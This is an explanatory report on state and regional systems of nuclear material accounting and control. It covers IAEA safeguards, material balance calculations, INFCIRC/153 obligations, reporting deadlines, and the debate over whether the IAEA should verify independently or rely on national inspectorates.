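# State and regional systems of nuclear material accounting and control

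## Nuclear material accounting and who does it

Nuclear material accounting establishes how much uranium, plutonium or thorium is present in a defined place and how that amount changes over a defined period. The companies and laboratories that handle the material do most of the work, and a national or regional authority supervises them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, then checks their results. The aim is to notice if material leaves peaceful use and, by making discovery likely, to discourage governments from diverting it.

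The IAEA was founded in 1957. Under its Statute, it promotes the peaceful uses of atomic energy and tries to ensure that its assistance serves no military purpose. Its verification role grew after the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five parties as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards, the measures by which the IAEA verifies that nuclear material declared for peaceful use does not go into weapons. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared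 responsibility* (2026).

### The materials and the amounts that matter

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that fissions readily, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. It can be turned into material for a bomb in two main ways. An enrichment plant can raise the share of uranium-235, or a reactor can turn some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant then separates from the spent fuel. Accounts cover the feedstock as well as weapon-usable material because both routes start with it.

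The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) divides nuclear material into direct-use and indirect-use material. Direct-use material can go into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or time in a reactor. It includes plutonium, uranium-233 (which reactors make from thorium) and high-enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235). Indirect-use material needs more processing first. Uranium ore stays outside the accounting system, and full accounting begins only once uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment.

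The IAEA has set a significant quantity for each nuclear material, which is the approximate amount for which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The figure differs from a critical mass because it allows for losses in processing and manufacture.

| Material | Use | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Direct | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | Direct | 8 kg |
| High-enriched uranium | Direct | 25 kg of contained uranium-235 |
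| Low-enriched uranium | Indirect | 75 kg of contained uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | Indirect | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium | Indirect | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | Indirect | 20 tonnes |

The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium or high-enriched uranium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days. Plutonium in spent fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. These estimates influence how often inspectors need to check the material. In a July 2025 letter, the agency reminded the Iranian government that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of high-enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2025).

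Under the type of agreement that the NPT requires of states without nuclear weapons, diversion means removing nuclear material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Because of the last phrase, inspectors do not have to prove that anyone meant to build a bomb if, for example, 30 kg of plutonium is gone and nobody can say where. The removal may happen all at once or in small amounts over many months, and the IAEA plans for both.

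### Operator, authority and inspectorate

The operator of a facility measures its nuclear material within material balance areas. Each area is part of a facility, or sometimes a place outside one, with a boundary that allows staff to measure whatever crosses it and to establish what is inside when they need to. Most facilities form a single area, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), while large manufacturing and reprocessing plants often need several. Moving a drum across the boundary produces an entry in the reports to the IAEA, but moving it between shelves inside the area does not.

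The operator also takes a physical inventory, commonly once a year. This is the sum of all measured or derived estimates of the material on hand in the area at a given time. It relies on estimates because some of the material sits in pipes, filters and process equipment, where staff can often only calculate the amount from a model.

The safeguards authority is the public body that oversees operators and runs the state system, this report's term for a country's arrangements for accounting for and controlling its nuclear material. The authority sets the accounting rules, checks how well operators follow them, sends the reports to the IAEA and arranges access for its inspectors. According to the IAEA handbook, a state system has a national aim, to know where the material is and help detect loss or unauthorised use, and an international aim, to give the IAEA something to verify. Even a state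 with hardly any nuclear material must have a working system, according to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016). Regional bodies perform these functions for several states: Euratom in the European Union, and ABACC in Brazil and Argentina.

The IAEA checks last and repeats part of the work. Its inspectors compare the facility's records with the state's reports, count and identify items, check seals and camera recordings, weigh containers and take samples for laboratory analysis. They also assess the state system. When the IAEA estimates how much routine inspection a facility needs, it considers how effective the state system is and how independent the operator is of that system. An effective state system can therefore mean fewer inspections.

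The usual unit of inspection effort is the person-day, a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for at most eight hours in total. A one-hour visit counts as a full person-day, and two inspectors on site for three days use six. Agreements cap the number of person-days. For a fuel plant that handles 50,000 kg a year of uranium enriched to 4%, the IAEA formula for that type of plant gives a ceiling of 132 person-days of routine inspection a year, while the ceiling for a plant handling large amounts of plutonium is at least 450. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, but this figure does not convert directly into person-days because the IAEA includes travel and rest in calendar days.

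### The material balance

Suppose that the same fuel plant starts its year with 10,000 kg of uranium. It receives 50,000 kg, ships 49,600 kg and finds 10,380 kg when it takes its closing inventory. The balance equation is:

**MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing physical stock**

10,000 + 50,000 − 49,600 − 10,380 = 20 kg

The first three terms give the book inventory, 10,400 kg, which is what the plant should hold. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory minus the physical inventory, so it is negative when the staff find more material than the books record. In the full equation, "receipts" covers every increase and "shipments" every decrease, including measured waste.

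Whether 20 kg is a problem depends on the kind of facility. At most reactors the material consists of sealed, numbered fuel assemblies. Staff should be able to count these exactly, so any MUF other than zero points to a mistake or missing material. A fuel plant handles powder and thousands of small pellets. Powder can't be counted, so staff weigh it, take a small sample, and measure the sample's uranium content and enrichment, and each step adds some error. The IAEA handbook compares nuclear accounting with financial accounting but warns of vast differences between them. Measurement error is surely one of these differences. A cashier's till can balance to the cent, but because of measurement error, an MUF of exactly zero every year would be suspicious at a fuel plant.

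So analysts compare MUF with its uncertainty. They combine the measurement errors in all the terms of the equation into a standard deviation, σ. The IAEA expects a uranium fuel plant to close its balance with a relative uncertainty of about 0.3%, a figure based on operating experience in the 1970s. For the 50,000 kg that came in, σ is therefore about 150 kg. Analysts typically treat an MUF within two or three standard deviations of zero, here 300 or 450 kg, as consistent with no loss. Twenty kilograms is far inside that range. It is also a small amount in weapons terms, because at 4% enrichment it contains 0.8 kg of uranium-235, about a hundredth of a significant quantity.

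Annual accounting is much less able to detect losses of plutonium. The expected uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing is 1%, so a plant that separated 1,000 kg a year would have a σ of about 10 kg, which is more than the 8 kg significant quantity. With an alarm threshold of two standard deviations, the loss of a full significant quantity would trigger an alarm only about 12% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more losses but cause more false alarms, and even at two standard deviations, nearly one in twenty balances with no real loss triggers one. Because annual accounts are not enough at such a plant, operators may draw up balances far more often, and the IAEA adds cameras and seals and may keep inspectors on site continuously.

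Several years of results can reveal more than any one result. Random errors fall on both sides of zero and tend to cancel. If the fuel plant instead reports an MUF of +200 kg every year, no single result passes the 300 kg threshold, but the total after ten years is 2,000 kg. That is more than four times the standard deviation that independent random errors would produce over the decade, and it contains 80 kg of uranium-235, which is more than a significant quantity. Something other than random error is causing it, but the cause may not be theft. A badly calibrated scale could be responsible, since a constant bias accumulates just as a theft would. So could uranium building up in the ducts, or waste that holds more uranium than the staff think. According to the handbook, MUF is "not in itself an indication that diversion has occurred", but it estimates how much material might have been available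 to divert.

A small MUF does not rule out diversion. A diverter can let the loss appear as MUF, hoping that it is hidden by measurement error. The diverter can also empty drums that the records continue to list as full. The balance then shows no discrepancy, and only someone who measures the drums will discover the loss.

This is why the IAEA makes its own measurements, though it does not need to measure everything. Suppose the fuel plant's closing stock is in 415 drums of 25 kg, each containing 1 kg of uranium-235. A diverter would have to empty 75 drums to obtain a significant quantity. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors who check 13 drums at random have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 75. If the diverter instead took a little from every drum, inspectors could detect it only with more precise instruments and laboratory analysis.

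### Types of agreement, and material outside the books

The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Under a voluntary offer agreement, one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states lists the civil material or facilities it offers for inspection, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The Additional Protocol supplements an existing agreement, chiefly to help the IAEA look for undeclared activity. It gives the IAEA more information and wider access, for instance to uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and other buildings on a nuclear site.

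The Additional Protocol is needed because accounting lets inspectors check only the material that somebody entered in the books. A comprehensive agreement legally covers undeclared material too, but the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities for two decades, until it emerged in the early 1990s that some states with such agreements had undeclared material at undeclared places. More recently, inspectors found 73 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium metal in Syria, according to Arab News' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* (2026). That is about seven significant quantities. The IAEA attributed the material to the former government of Bashar Assad, and Syrian officials denied any military intent.

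When a state has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material in the country, not just the declared stock, remains in peaceful activities. According to a 2026 EU statement to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the agency has reached this "broader conclusion" for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others.

The IAEA can also lose track of declared material if its inspectors lose access to it. As of June 2026, the agency had been unable to inspect the Iranian nuclear facilities hit in the 2025 war. It had no information on Iran's enriched uranium stockpile and said in a confidential report that it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026).

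## What international law requires of a national accounting system

The comprehensive safeguards agreements that states sign under the NPT follow one template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153 (Corrected). The template is not binding by itself. Most of its 116 paragraphs open with "The Agreement should provide", and according to the IAEA's printed edition, the Board of Governors asked the Director General to use it as the basis for negotiations. A state's obligations are set out in the agreement it signs and in the Subsidiary Arrangements, a separate document that specifies the details and has an attachment for each facility. The IAEA and the state can change those details without amending the agreement.

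### The duty and its four paragraphs

The committee that worked out the template in 1970 wanted a national organisation in each state to lay the foundations for international safeguards as far as possible, according to the IAEA's *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, an article from the mid-1970s. Paragraph 7 makes this a duty by requiring the state to "establish and maintain a system of accounting for and control of" all nuclear material under safeguards. The IAEA then verifies the "findings of the State's system". It must make independent measurements and observations, and take due account of the state system's technical effectiveness. Inspectors therefore start from the state's own conclusions, for example that a plant holds 10,380 kg of uranium and that another 20 kg is unaccounted for.

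Under paragraph 31, the IAEA must also "make full use" of the state system and avoid unnecessary duplication of the state's work. Governments have long disputed how much independent checking this leaves for the IAEA to do.

Paragraph 32 defines the contents of the system. The state must divide its nuclear material among material balance areas and, as appropriate, provide for:

- measuring the material that enters, leaves or remains in each area
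- estimating the errors in those measurements
- reviewing differences between a shipper's figure and the receiver's
- taking a physical inventory
- evaluating unmeasured losses and material that has built up unmeasured, for example in pipes
- keeping records and reports of stocks and changes for each area
- making sure that people carry out the accounting procedures correctly
- reporting to the IAEA

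The words "as appropriate" allow a country with a small nuclear programme to do less. For instance, a country with only reactors and storage facilities does not have to report measurement uncertainties for reactor fuel, which inspectors can usually count.

Paragraph 81 lists the criteria the IAEA uses to decide how often and how intensively to inspect a facility, within the limits on routine inspection. Most concern the material, the country's fuel cycle and its nuclear trade. Under paragraph 81(b), which concerns the state system, the IAEA considers how far the state has put the paragraph 32 measures in place, how promptly its reports arrive, whether they agree with the agency's own verification, and how large the material unaccounted for (MUF) is and how accurately it is measured. It also considers "the extent to which the operators of facilities are functionally independent" of the state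 system.

Functional independence means that the people who check the accounts do not also run the plant. If one manager is responsible for both, the state's report adds little to the operator's. The 1970s article focused particularly on countries where the state operates the nuclear facilities, and advised them to clearly separate running a plant from accounting for its material.

Paragraph 81(b) makes independence a matter of degree. A government can let an operator run the state system without breaching the paragraph, but doing so weakens its case for fewer inspections. The IAEA's 2016 guidance for states is firmer and includes an independent authority among the things that a country's legal framework must provide for. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018) describes one country that moved its authority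 from the Ministry of Trade and Energy to the Ministry of Environment because the trade and energy ministry had ties to the nuclear industry.

INFCIRC/153 contains no formula for how much a good state system reduces the number of inspections. In the 1970s the IAEA distinguished two levels of assurance. At level I, the usual one, the state authority checked that operators could account for their material. At level II it continuously verified that their accounting had been effective, which is close to what the IAEA does. For states that achieved level II, the Board accepted that the IAEA could aim to detect a larger missing quantity, and the agency would verify physical inventories less often than the state did. But the IAEA conceded that nobody had quantified how a stricter state system would improve the agency's own conclusions.

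If a state's accounts are poor, the IAEA can carry out more routine inspection, but only up to the ceiling, which is 132 person-days a year at the fuel plant described above. If the state's information is inadequate, the IAEA can also ask for a special inspection beyond that ceiling, but it must consult the state first.

### One shipment through the books

Suppose a conversion plant sends 20 drums of uranium powder to that fuel plant, in the same country. Each drum holds 25 kg of uranium enriched to 4%. Staff at the conversion plant weigh the drums, analyse samples and enter a decrease of 500 kg in their books for 3 March, along with the batch's identity and the area that will receive it. The plant must keep these records, and the weighing, sampling and calibration data behind the figure, for at least five years.

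The drums arrive on 5 March, and the fuel plant measures only 499 kg. Under the model regulation in the IAEA's 2018 guide, which states can adapt, the two companies would then ask the safeguards authority for a check measurement. The result is final for accounting purposes. If it confirms the lower figure, the fuel plant has a receipt of 500 kg and a shipper/receiver difference of 1 kg.

Under the same model regulation, the conversion plant reports the shipment to the authority by the end of the next working day, and the fuel plant reports the receipt by 10 March. The authority checks both reports, puts them into the IAEA's format and sends the agency an inventory change report for each area. These are due by 30 April, 30 days after the end of the month in which the drums moved, so the IAEA may not learn of a shipment on 3 March for 58 days. This delay matters little for low-enriched powder,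 but a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components within days, so reports on this schedule would come far too late to give warning by themselves. Inspectors therefore also examine records and material at the plant.

At the end of the year, the fuel plant takes its physical inventory. INFCIRC/153 sets no interval for this, but the model regulation allows at most 12 months between inventories. The state then sends the IAEA a material balance report, with a list of every batch on hand. In this report, the state adjusts the book inventory for the shipper/receiver difference before calculating MUF. With the plant's earlier figures, the 1 kg difference on a known shipment lowers the book inventory from 10,400 kg to 10,399 kg. The physical inventory is 10,380 kg, so MUF is 19 kg instead of 20 kg.

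The IAEA can now match the conversion plant's decrease with the fuel plant's increase. Besides their usual checks of records and material, its inspectors investigate possible causes of material unaccounted for (MUF) and of the shipper/receiver difference. For each material balance area, the agency then reports to the state the MUF over the period and the limits of accuracy of that figure. It also sends the state its own version of the book inventory twice a year.

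An export needs advance notice if it exceeds one effective kilogram, a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapon use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For enriched uranium, the authority multiplies the weight in kilograms by the square of the enrichment, so the 20 drums come to 500 × 0.04² = 0.8 effective kilograms. The state could export them without advance notice, but a second such consignment to the same country within three months would bring the total to 1.6 effective kilograms, and the state would have to notify the IAEA. Inspectors could then verify and seal the drums before they left, but could not delay the shipment. The importing state reports the arrival, and the IAEA checks that the material reached its declared destination.

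These are the main deadlines. Those in the middle column come from the model regulation and bind operators only where a state adopts them.

| Event | Operator to authority | State to IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement enters into force | None | Initial report on all material within 30 days of the end of that month |
| Shipment | End of the next working day | Within 30 days of the end of the month |
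| Receipt | 5 days | Within 30 days of the end of the month |
| Physical inventory | Balance report within 10 days of the start | Balance report within 30 days |
| Export above one effective kilogram | 60 days before shipment | Normally two weeks before preparation for shipping |
| Suspected loss | Call within 2 hours, written report within 14 days | Special report "without delay" |

Oddly, the model regulation gives an operator 10 days to send the balance report but 15 to reconcile the books with the physical inventory. A first report may therefore contain differences that are still unexplained, though INFCIRC/153 permits later corrections.

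A state must submit a special report if an unusual incident leads it to believe that it has, or may have, lost more material than a limit set in the Subsidiary Arrangements. It must also report if the containment around the material, such as a wall or a sealed container, has unexpectedly changed so that someone could remove material without authorisation. A significant delay in an international shipment is another reason to report. Because the duty depends largely on what the state itself believes, it is useful against theft and accidents, but a government that was diverting material would be unlikely to report it.

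### What domestic law has to supply

A safeguards agreement binds a government, not the companies, universities and hospitals that hold the material. In some countries, a ratified treaty automatically becomes part of national law. Even there, the IAEA advises governments to write specific regulations and designate a safeguards authority, because someone has to tell operators what to record and ensure that they do.

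The authority needs a legal mandate, a reliable budget and staff, though not necessarily many people. Among the five countries that the IAEA guide surveyed, the one with the most material had eight facilities and more than 21,000 batches in its accounts. Its authority had five operational staff, who spent about 60% of their time on safeguards.

The authority learns who has nuclear material through licensing. Under the model regulation, nobody may receive, possess, import, export or transfer any without a specific licence. The rule applies beyond power stations and fuel plants, so a hospital that imports a radiotherapy machine may need a licence for the depleted uranium in the machine's shielding. The IAEA can exempt small or non-nuclear uses from safeguards. In its guide, however, it urges states to keep exempted material in their own records, because they must bring it back under safeguards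 before exporting it or processing it with other safeguarded material.

National inspectors also need the power to enter sites, examine records, take measurements and collect samples. The guide recommends a legal means, such as a warrant, of compelling access to unlicensed places. Without one, a government could promise the IAEA access to a private workshop but be legally unable to provide it.

Penalties should rise with the seriousness of the breach. The guide starts with a written notice, then moves to binding requests and orders, closer scrutiny, suspension or loss of the licence, fines and prosecution. A serious breach can lead straight to the harsher measures. If the authority suspends a licence, it has to arrange for someone to look after the material in the meantime.

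A case from the United States shows these powers in use. The United States is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and was applying its domestic rules, but the accounting problem could arise at any reactor. In June 2000 the operator of the Millstone Unit 1 power plant found that two irradiated fuel rods were missing from their recorded location. Staff had separated them from their assemblies and put them in a container in the spent fuel pool. After a long investigation, the operator concluded that the rods had very likely gone to a disposal site for low-level radioactive waste. The regulator agreed and fined the company for failing to control and account for them.

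The regulator then ordered a wider check, requiring operators to confirm their records, look at every item in their pools and report back. Its inspectors eventually visited 73 sites and had no findings at 17. Every site with a violation had failed to take a physical inventory of all its nuclear material. The problems involved loose rods, fragments, pellets and instruments, never intact assemblies. The industry's accounting standard dated from 1974 and did not cover broken or separated rods, although more than 90% of reactor sites had experienced fuel damage or had replaced rods in an assembly. The regulator and the industry rewrote the standard.

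### Accounting and control

Accounting establishes what material is present, and control determines who may hold it, move it or get near it. Although "control" is in the name of the state system, none of the eight elements in paragraph 32 concerns locks, guards or staff access. The negotiators chose to leave these out. *Comparison Between Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security*, by Larsen, Crawford and Gibbs, reports that the negotiations ended with the IAEA treating control as the exclusive responsibility of the state, and direct monitoring of such measures as outside its remit.

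The two tasks also address different threats. Experts whom the IAEA convened in Tokyo in 1973 concluded that a state system is directed against diversion by "operators, individuals or groups within its jurisdiction". The IAEA has to consider that the government itself may be the diverter, and it cannot rely on a government to expose its own diversion. Larsen and colleagues instead assign the state system to safeguards, where the state is the suspect, and treat protection against thieves as a separate domestic programme. In practice, the same staff and records often serve both purposes, so how the system is classified matters less than whether its accounts are detailed enough for each.

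Larsen and colleagues argue that a strong domestic programme supplies most of what a state needs for its IAEA accounts, but that a system built only to satisfy the IAEA will typically fail to meet domestic goals. IAEA safeguards are meant to detect the loss of a significant quantity, with detection times that they put in months. A plant guarding against theft needs to notice the loss of a few grams much sooner. It also needs small material balance areas, so that staff can tell which room a loss came from, whereas the IAEA might treat a whole site as one area. And it needs measures beyond an annual balance, such as requiring two people to be present when anyone handles the material.

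United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires all states to account for and secure materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

### Reporting on activities without nuclear material

Under an Additional Protocol, the authority must also collect information from people who may never have handled uranium. The state must declare nuclear fuel cycle research that the government funds, authorises or controls, even if the research involves no nuclear material. It must also declare uranium mines, the buildings on nuclear sites, official plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years and the manufacture of specified nuclear equipment. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, and updates by 15 May each year. The state must report exports of listed equipment within 60 days of the end of each quarter.

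The IAEA can check these declarations against each other. If a country makes more enrichment equipment than its own plants need and its declared exports don't explain the surplus, the agency has reason to ask where it went, even if all the country's declared uranium is accounted for.

The authority has difficulty finding the people who must report. A university group that models enrichment on computers, or a factory that makes centrifuge parts, may have no nuclear licence and not know that the protocol applies to it. The authority therefore needs help from other ministries, and often a change in the law. One country in the IAEA guide widened its legal definition of "nuclear activity" to cover everything that the protocol required it to declare. Most of the paperwork can still be routine. In another country, about 190 of the 213 entries in the declaration described nuclear sites and their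 buildings, and only three concerned research.

The duty is weaker for private research that the government neither funds nor controls. The state must only make "every reasonable effort" to report such research, and only if it is specifically related to enrichment, reprocessing or the processing of certain wastes that contain weapon-usable material.

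## Independent checking and duplicated checking

INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA both to take its own measurements and to make full use of the state's work, but it has no rule for how far one can replace the other. In the 1970 negotiations, the United States stressed independent verification, while West Germany and Japan wanted the IAEA to rely largely on national findings. The Soviet Union favoured combining the two.

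Each side could find its own view in the final text. *Safeguards* is a set of recollections by five of the negotiators. In it, Ungerer, writing for the West German side, said that the IAEA now had "merely to verify the findings of the State's systems", while Kratzer, of the US Atomic Energy Commission, described the IAEA's right to verify data independently as the basic principle of the scheme. Imai, who worked in Japan's nuclear industry, admitted that delegates had not always understood the agreed wording in the same way.

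### The case for independence

The argument for independent checking is that the government itself might divert nuclear material. Because the state system belongs to that government, evidence from the system alone cannot rule out diversion. The IAEA therefore needs its own evidence.

A government that wanted a bomb might prefer to build a secret plant rather than divert declared material from one that inspectors visit. The undeclared material discovered in the early 1990s supports this. A secret plant is attractive partly because inspectors watch the declared ones. Imai argued that safeguards need not catch a diversion in the act, as long as they restrain governments enough to deter them from trying. Even deterrence requires some independence, because a government has little reason to fear discovery by inspectors who answer to it.

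Cooley and Moran point out in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards* that a national authority is typically part of the government and so "must be assumed to be complicit" in any diversion by the state. Separating the authority from the plant's management therefore protects against diversion by a dishonest manager but not against diversion ordered by the government.

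The premise is much weaker for a regional inspectorate. Euratom dealt directly with nuclear operators rather than governments in order to reduce national influence (Ozga, 2001, *The Principles of Nuclear Control*). A member government would presumably find it harder to silence Euratom's inspectors than its own. Countries outside Europe might still suspect the members of protecting one another, so a regional inspectorate makes concealment less likely but does not rule it out.

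Kratzer wrote that a finding of no diversion must rest on objective evidence and not on information from the inspected party. He accepted, however, that a state's own data can help to clear it if the IAEA has tested or authenticated them, and he expected independent verification to depend heavily on authenticating national data. Excluding all information from the inspected party would rule out most of what the IAEA uses, since operators and governments supply the accounts. Some of their evidence is also hard to tailor. At some plants the operator sends data to an electronic "mailbox", which stamps the time and prevents later changes. If the fuel plant declares the contents of its 415 drums this way before anyone knows which 13 the inspectors will open, those 13 drums test the whole declaration.

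### The case for reliance

Supporters of reliance on national and regional inspectorates point to the shortage of inspectors. They argue that measuring material again adds little if a competent inspectorate has already measured it, and that the IAEA should send its inspectors elsewhere.

In 2024 IAEA inspectors had over 1,300 facilities to cover and made more than 3,000 inspections, only two or three per facility on average, and the agency expects the amount of material and the number of facilities to keep growing. It is also short of money. The United States and China together owe 45% of its budget and have increasingly paid late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, warned that without significant payments soon, the IAEA would be unable to meet its legal obligations. The *Briefing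 Background Paper for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970) had already warned that applying the IAEA's existing approach to a fast-growing industry could become extremely expensive within 20 years and would probably be inefficient. It advised the delegation to support Japan.

But a shortage of inspectors does not justify treating an unchecked figure as checked. If the IAEA lacks the resources for a measurement, it can draw a weaker conclusion and say so. It can also save labour without trusting national inspectors, by using random sampling or remote monitoring. By the end of 2013 the agency had 278 remote monitoring systems at 123 facilities, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

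The second premise, that a competent inspectorate has already measured the material, is sometimes false. Cooley and Moran describe authorities that no longer find any differences when they take measurements at well-run plants. Such an authority may stop measuring there and only audit the operator's procedures. More basically, competence protects against error but not dishonesty. A skilled inspectorate that wanted to hide a diversion would produce more convincing false accounts than a clumsy one.

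Cooley and Moran partly agree that repeating a measurement adds little. They write that when national and IAEA inspectors work at a plant in parallel, the national inspection gives limited additional assurance, and that it would be worth more if it took place before the state submitted its figures. How much a repeat measurement adds depends on why the original result might be wrong. A second reading will reveal whether the national inspectors lied about the first, but it will repeat the error if it is taken on the same faulty scale.

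### Five ways to use another inspectorate's work

Suppose that national inspectors are due to check 20 drums at the fuel plant. The IAEA has several options short of ignoring them:

- delegate the check and accept the national result without collecting any evidence
- observe the national team as it weighs and samples the drums
- share the tasks, so that, for example, one team weighs the drums while the other takes samples
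- re-measure a sample, say five of the 20 drums
- repeat the check in full by measuring all 20 again

If the IAEA delegates checking, it cannot defend its conclusion when somebody challenges it. In the 1970s the IAEA held that it alone was responsible for detecting diversion in time and that this responsibility "cannot be transferred".

Observation shows whether the national team works properly, but the IAEA still depends on the team's equipment and perhaps on its choice of drums. In the 1970s the agency planned to use observation to judge how effective a state system was, and its own measurements to look for missing material.

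The IAEA agreed a partnership with Euratom in 1992, and their joint inspections, equipment and training have already saved a good deal of work. Cooley and Moran say that the procedures for such sharing must keep the IAEA's findings independent, and that the IAEA must be able to authenticate and calibrate any shared instrument itself.

Re-measurement and full repetition both give the IAEA direct evidence about the drums that the national team has already checked, but they provide no information about the other 395. To cover those, the IAEA has to draw its own random sample from the whole store. IAEA plans in the 1970s provided for separate random samples for the agency and the state.

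### What a second check is worth

In a simple example, a store holds 100 items, and someone has falsified 10 of them. Each of the two inspectorates draws its own random sample without replacement, independently of the other. Measurement is perfect, so checking a falsified item always reveals it.

A national or regional inspectorate checks 20 items. The probability that all 20 are genuine is:

(90/100) × (89/99) × … × (71/81) = 9.5%

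So the inspectorate finds at least one falsified item with probability 90.5%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it conceals whatever it finds. If the IAEA relies on the inspectorate alone, the chance of detection falls to 0.9 × 90.5% = 81.4%. The IAEA can try to improve on this in several ways.

| Extra work after the first 20 checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| IAEA re-measures 5 of the same 20 | 85.6% |
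| First inspectorate checks 5 more items | 85.7% |
| IAEA checks 5 items drawn from all 100 | 89.2% |
| IAEA re-measures all of the same 20 | 90.5% |
| IAEA checks 20 items drawn from all 100 | 98.2% |

Five more checks by the first inspectorate help only if it is honest, so even if it checked all 100 items, the chance of detection could not rise above 90%. Five checks by the IAEA have a 41.6% chance of finding a falsified item whether or not the first inspectorate is honest, so they detect 41.6% of the cases that it missed or concealed.

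Re-measuring all 20 items is inefficient. It takes four times as much IAEA work as five fresh checks and adds only 1.3 percentage points. The result, 90.5%, is the same as if the IAEA had checked 20 items on its own. Re-measurement is duplication because it gives the IAEA information it already has if the first inspectorate is honest. The five fresh checks are useful redundancy because they can succeed both where the first inspectorate did not look and where it did not tell the truth.

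Whether checks can fail independently matters more than which inspectorate does them. Suppose the inspectors are all honest, but there is a 10% chance that someone has tampered with an instrument that both teams use, so that every falsified item looks genuine. Five IAEA checks with that instrument now raise the chance of detection only to 85.0%, slightly less than five more checks by the first team would, because the IAEA may pick items that the first team has already checked. This is why Cooley and Moran's condition about authenticating shared equipment is important.

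The example leaves out cost. The first inspectorate would have to check 16 more items to match the IAEA's five, but those extra checks might still be cheaper if its inspectors live nearby and the IAEA's have to fly in. This substitution works only up to the 90% ceiling, and only if the chance of concealment is about 10%.

The 10% chance of concealment is illustrative and may be far too low for a national authority. If the government is the diverter and controls the inspectorate, the chance is close to 100%, and the first 20 checks give the IAEA almost no assurance. The IAEA's own five checks would then detect the falsification with a probability of only 41.6%, and it would need 20 checks of its own to restore the probability to 90.5%. The national inspectorate could still be very good at catching a thief or a careless operator. For a regional inspectorate, the chance of concealment probably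 lies between 10% and 100%, which gives the IAEA a reason to rely on it more than on an equally skilled national one.

### State systems in the state-level approach

In 2001 the IAEA began drawing up separate safeguards plans for individual states, called state-level approaches. Under the version it set out in 2014, analysts identify the technically plausible paths by which a state could obtain material for a weapon. For example, a state might secretly reprocess spent fuel from a declared reactor and turn the plutonium into metal. The analysts set objectives along each path, such as detecting the removal of spent fuel. They then rank the objectives and choose measures to meet them. By 2014 the IAEA had plans for 53 states, all of which had an Additional Protocol and a broader conclusion.

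The IAEA considers six "state-specific factors":

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about the state
- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of the state or regional system
- the IAEA's ability to use certain measures there, such as remote monitoring
- the state's cooperation with the IAEA
- the IAEA's experience of applying safeguards in the state

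To assess a state or regional system, the IAEA considers whether the system carries out its own inspections or audits and has and uses its own verification equipment. It also considers whether facilities have quality assurance for their accounting that meets an international standard, and whether the accounting data meet international targets. Good results make savings possible through measures such as joint inspections or the use of national inspection data.

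According to Cooley and Moran, the quality of the state system should affect how much work the IAEA does, but not what it must be able to detect. This is stricter than the 1970s policy, which let the IAEA look only for larger losses where the state system was strong. The IAEA may do more checks at a plant in a state with a weak system than at a similar plant elsewhere, and it typically offers training as well.

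The savings from a strong system are harder to achieve. The 2014 document gives the use of national inspection data as an example, but Cooley and Moran report that the IAEA had not worked out how to use a state authority's records to save effort without losing effectiveness. Those records could increase confidence in the accounts if national inspectors collected more detail than the IAEA did, but they come from a body that the IAEA must assume would help to hide a diversion.

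Some governments object that the approach treats states unequally. Under the older system, the IAEA applied the same requirements to the same type of facility in all states with the same type of agreement. Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, argued that tailoring the effort to each state made safeguards "prone to politicization", since the IAEA might be pressured to punish some countries and reward the loyalty of others. He called the factors on cooperation and past experience subjective, and said the factor on the fuel cycle was so vague that it could cover almost anything. He did not make these complaints about the factor on state systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) reported that Russia had also asked whether using information from third parties would bias safeguards.

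The IAEA replied that the factors were factual and excluded political considerations, that it would use the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement, and that it was not trying to shift effort from one group of states to another. In September 2014 its General Conference added that a state must agree to the practical arrangements for new measures in the field. The EU restated its support for the state-level concept in 2026.

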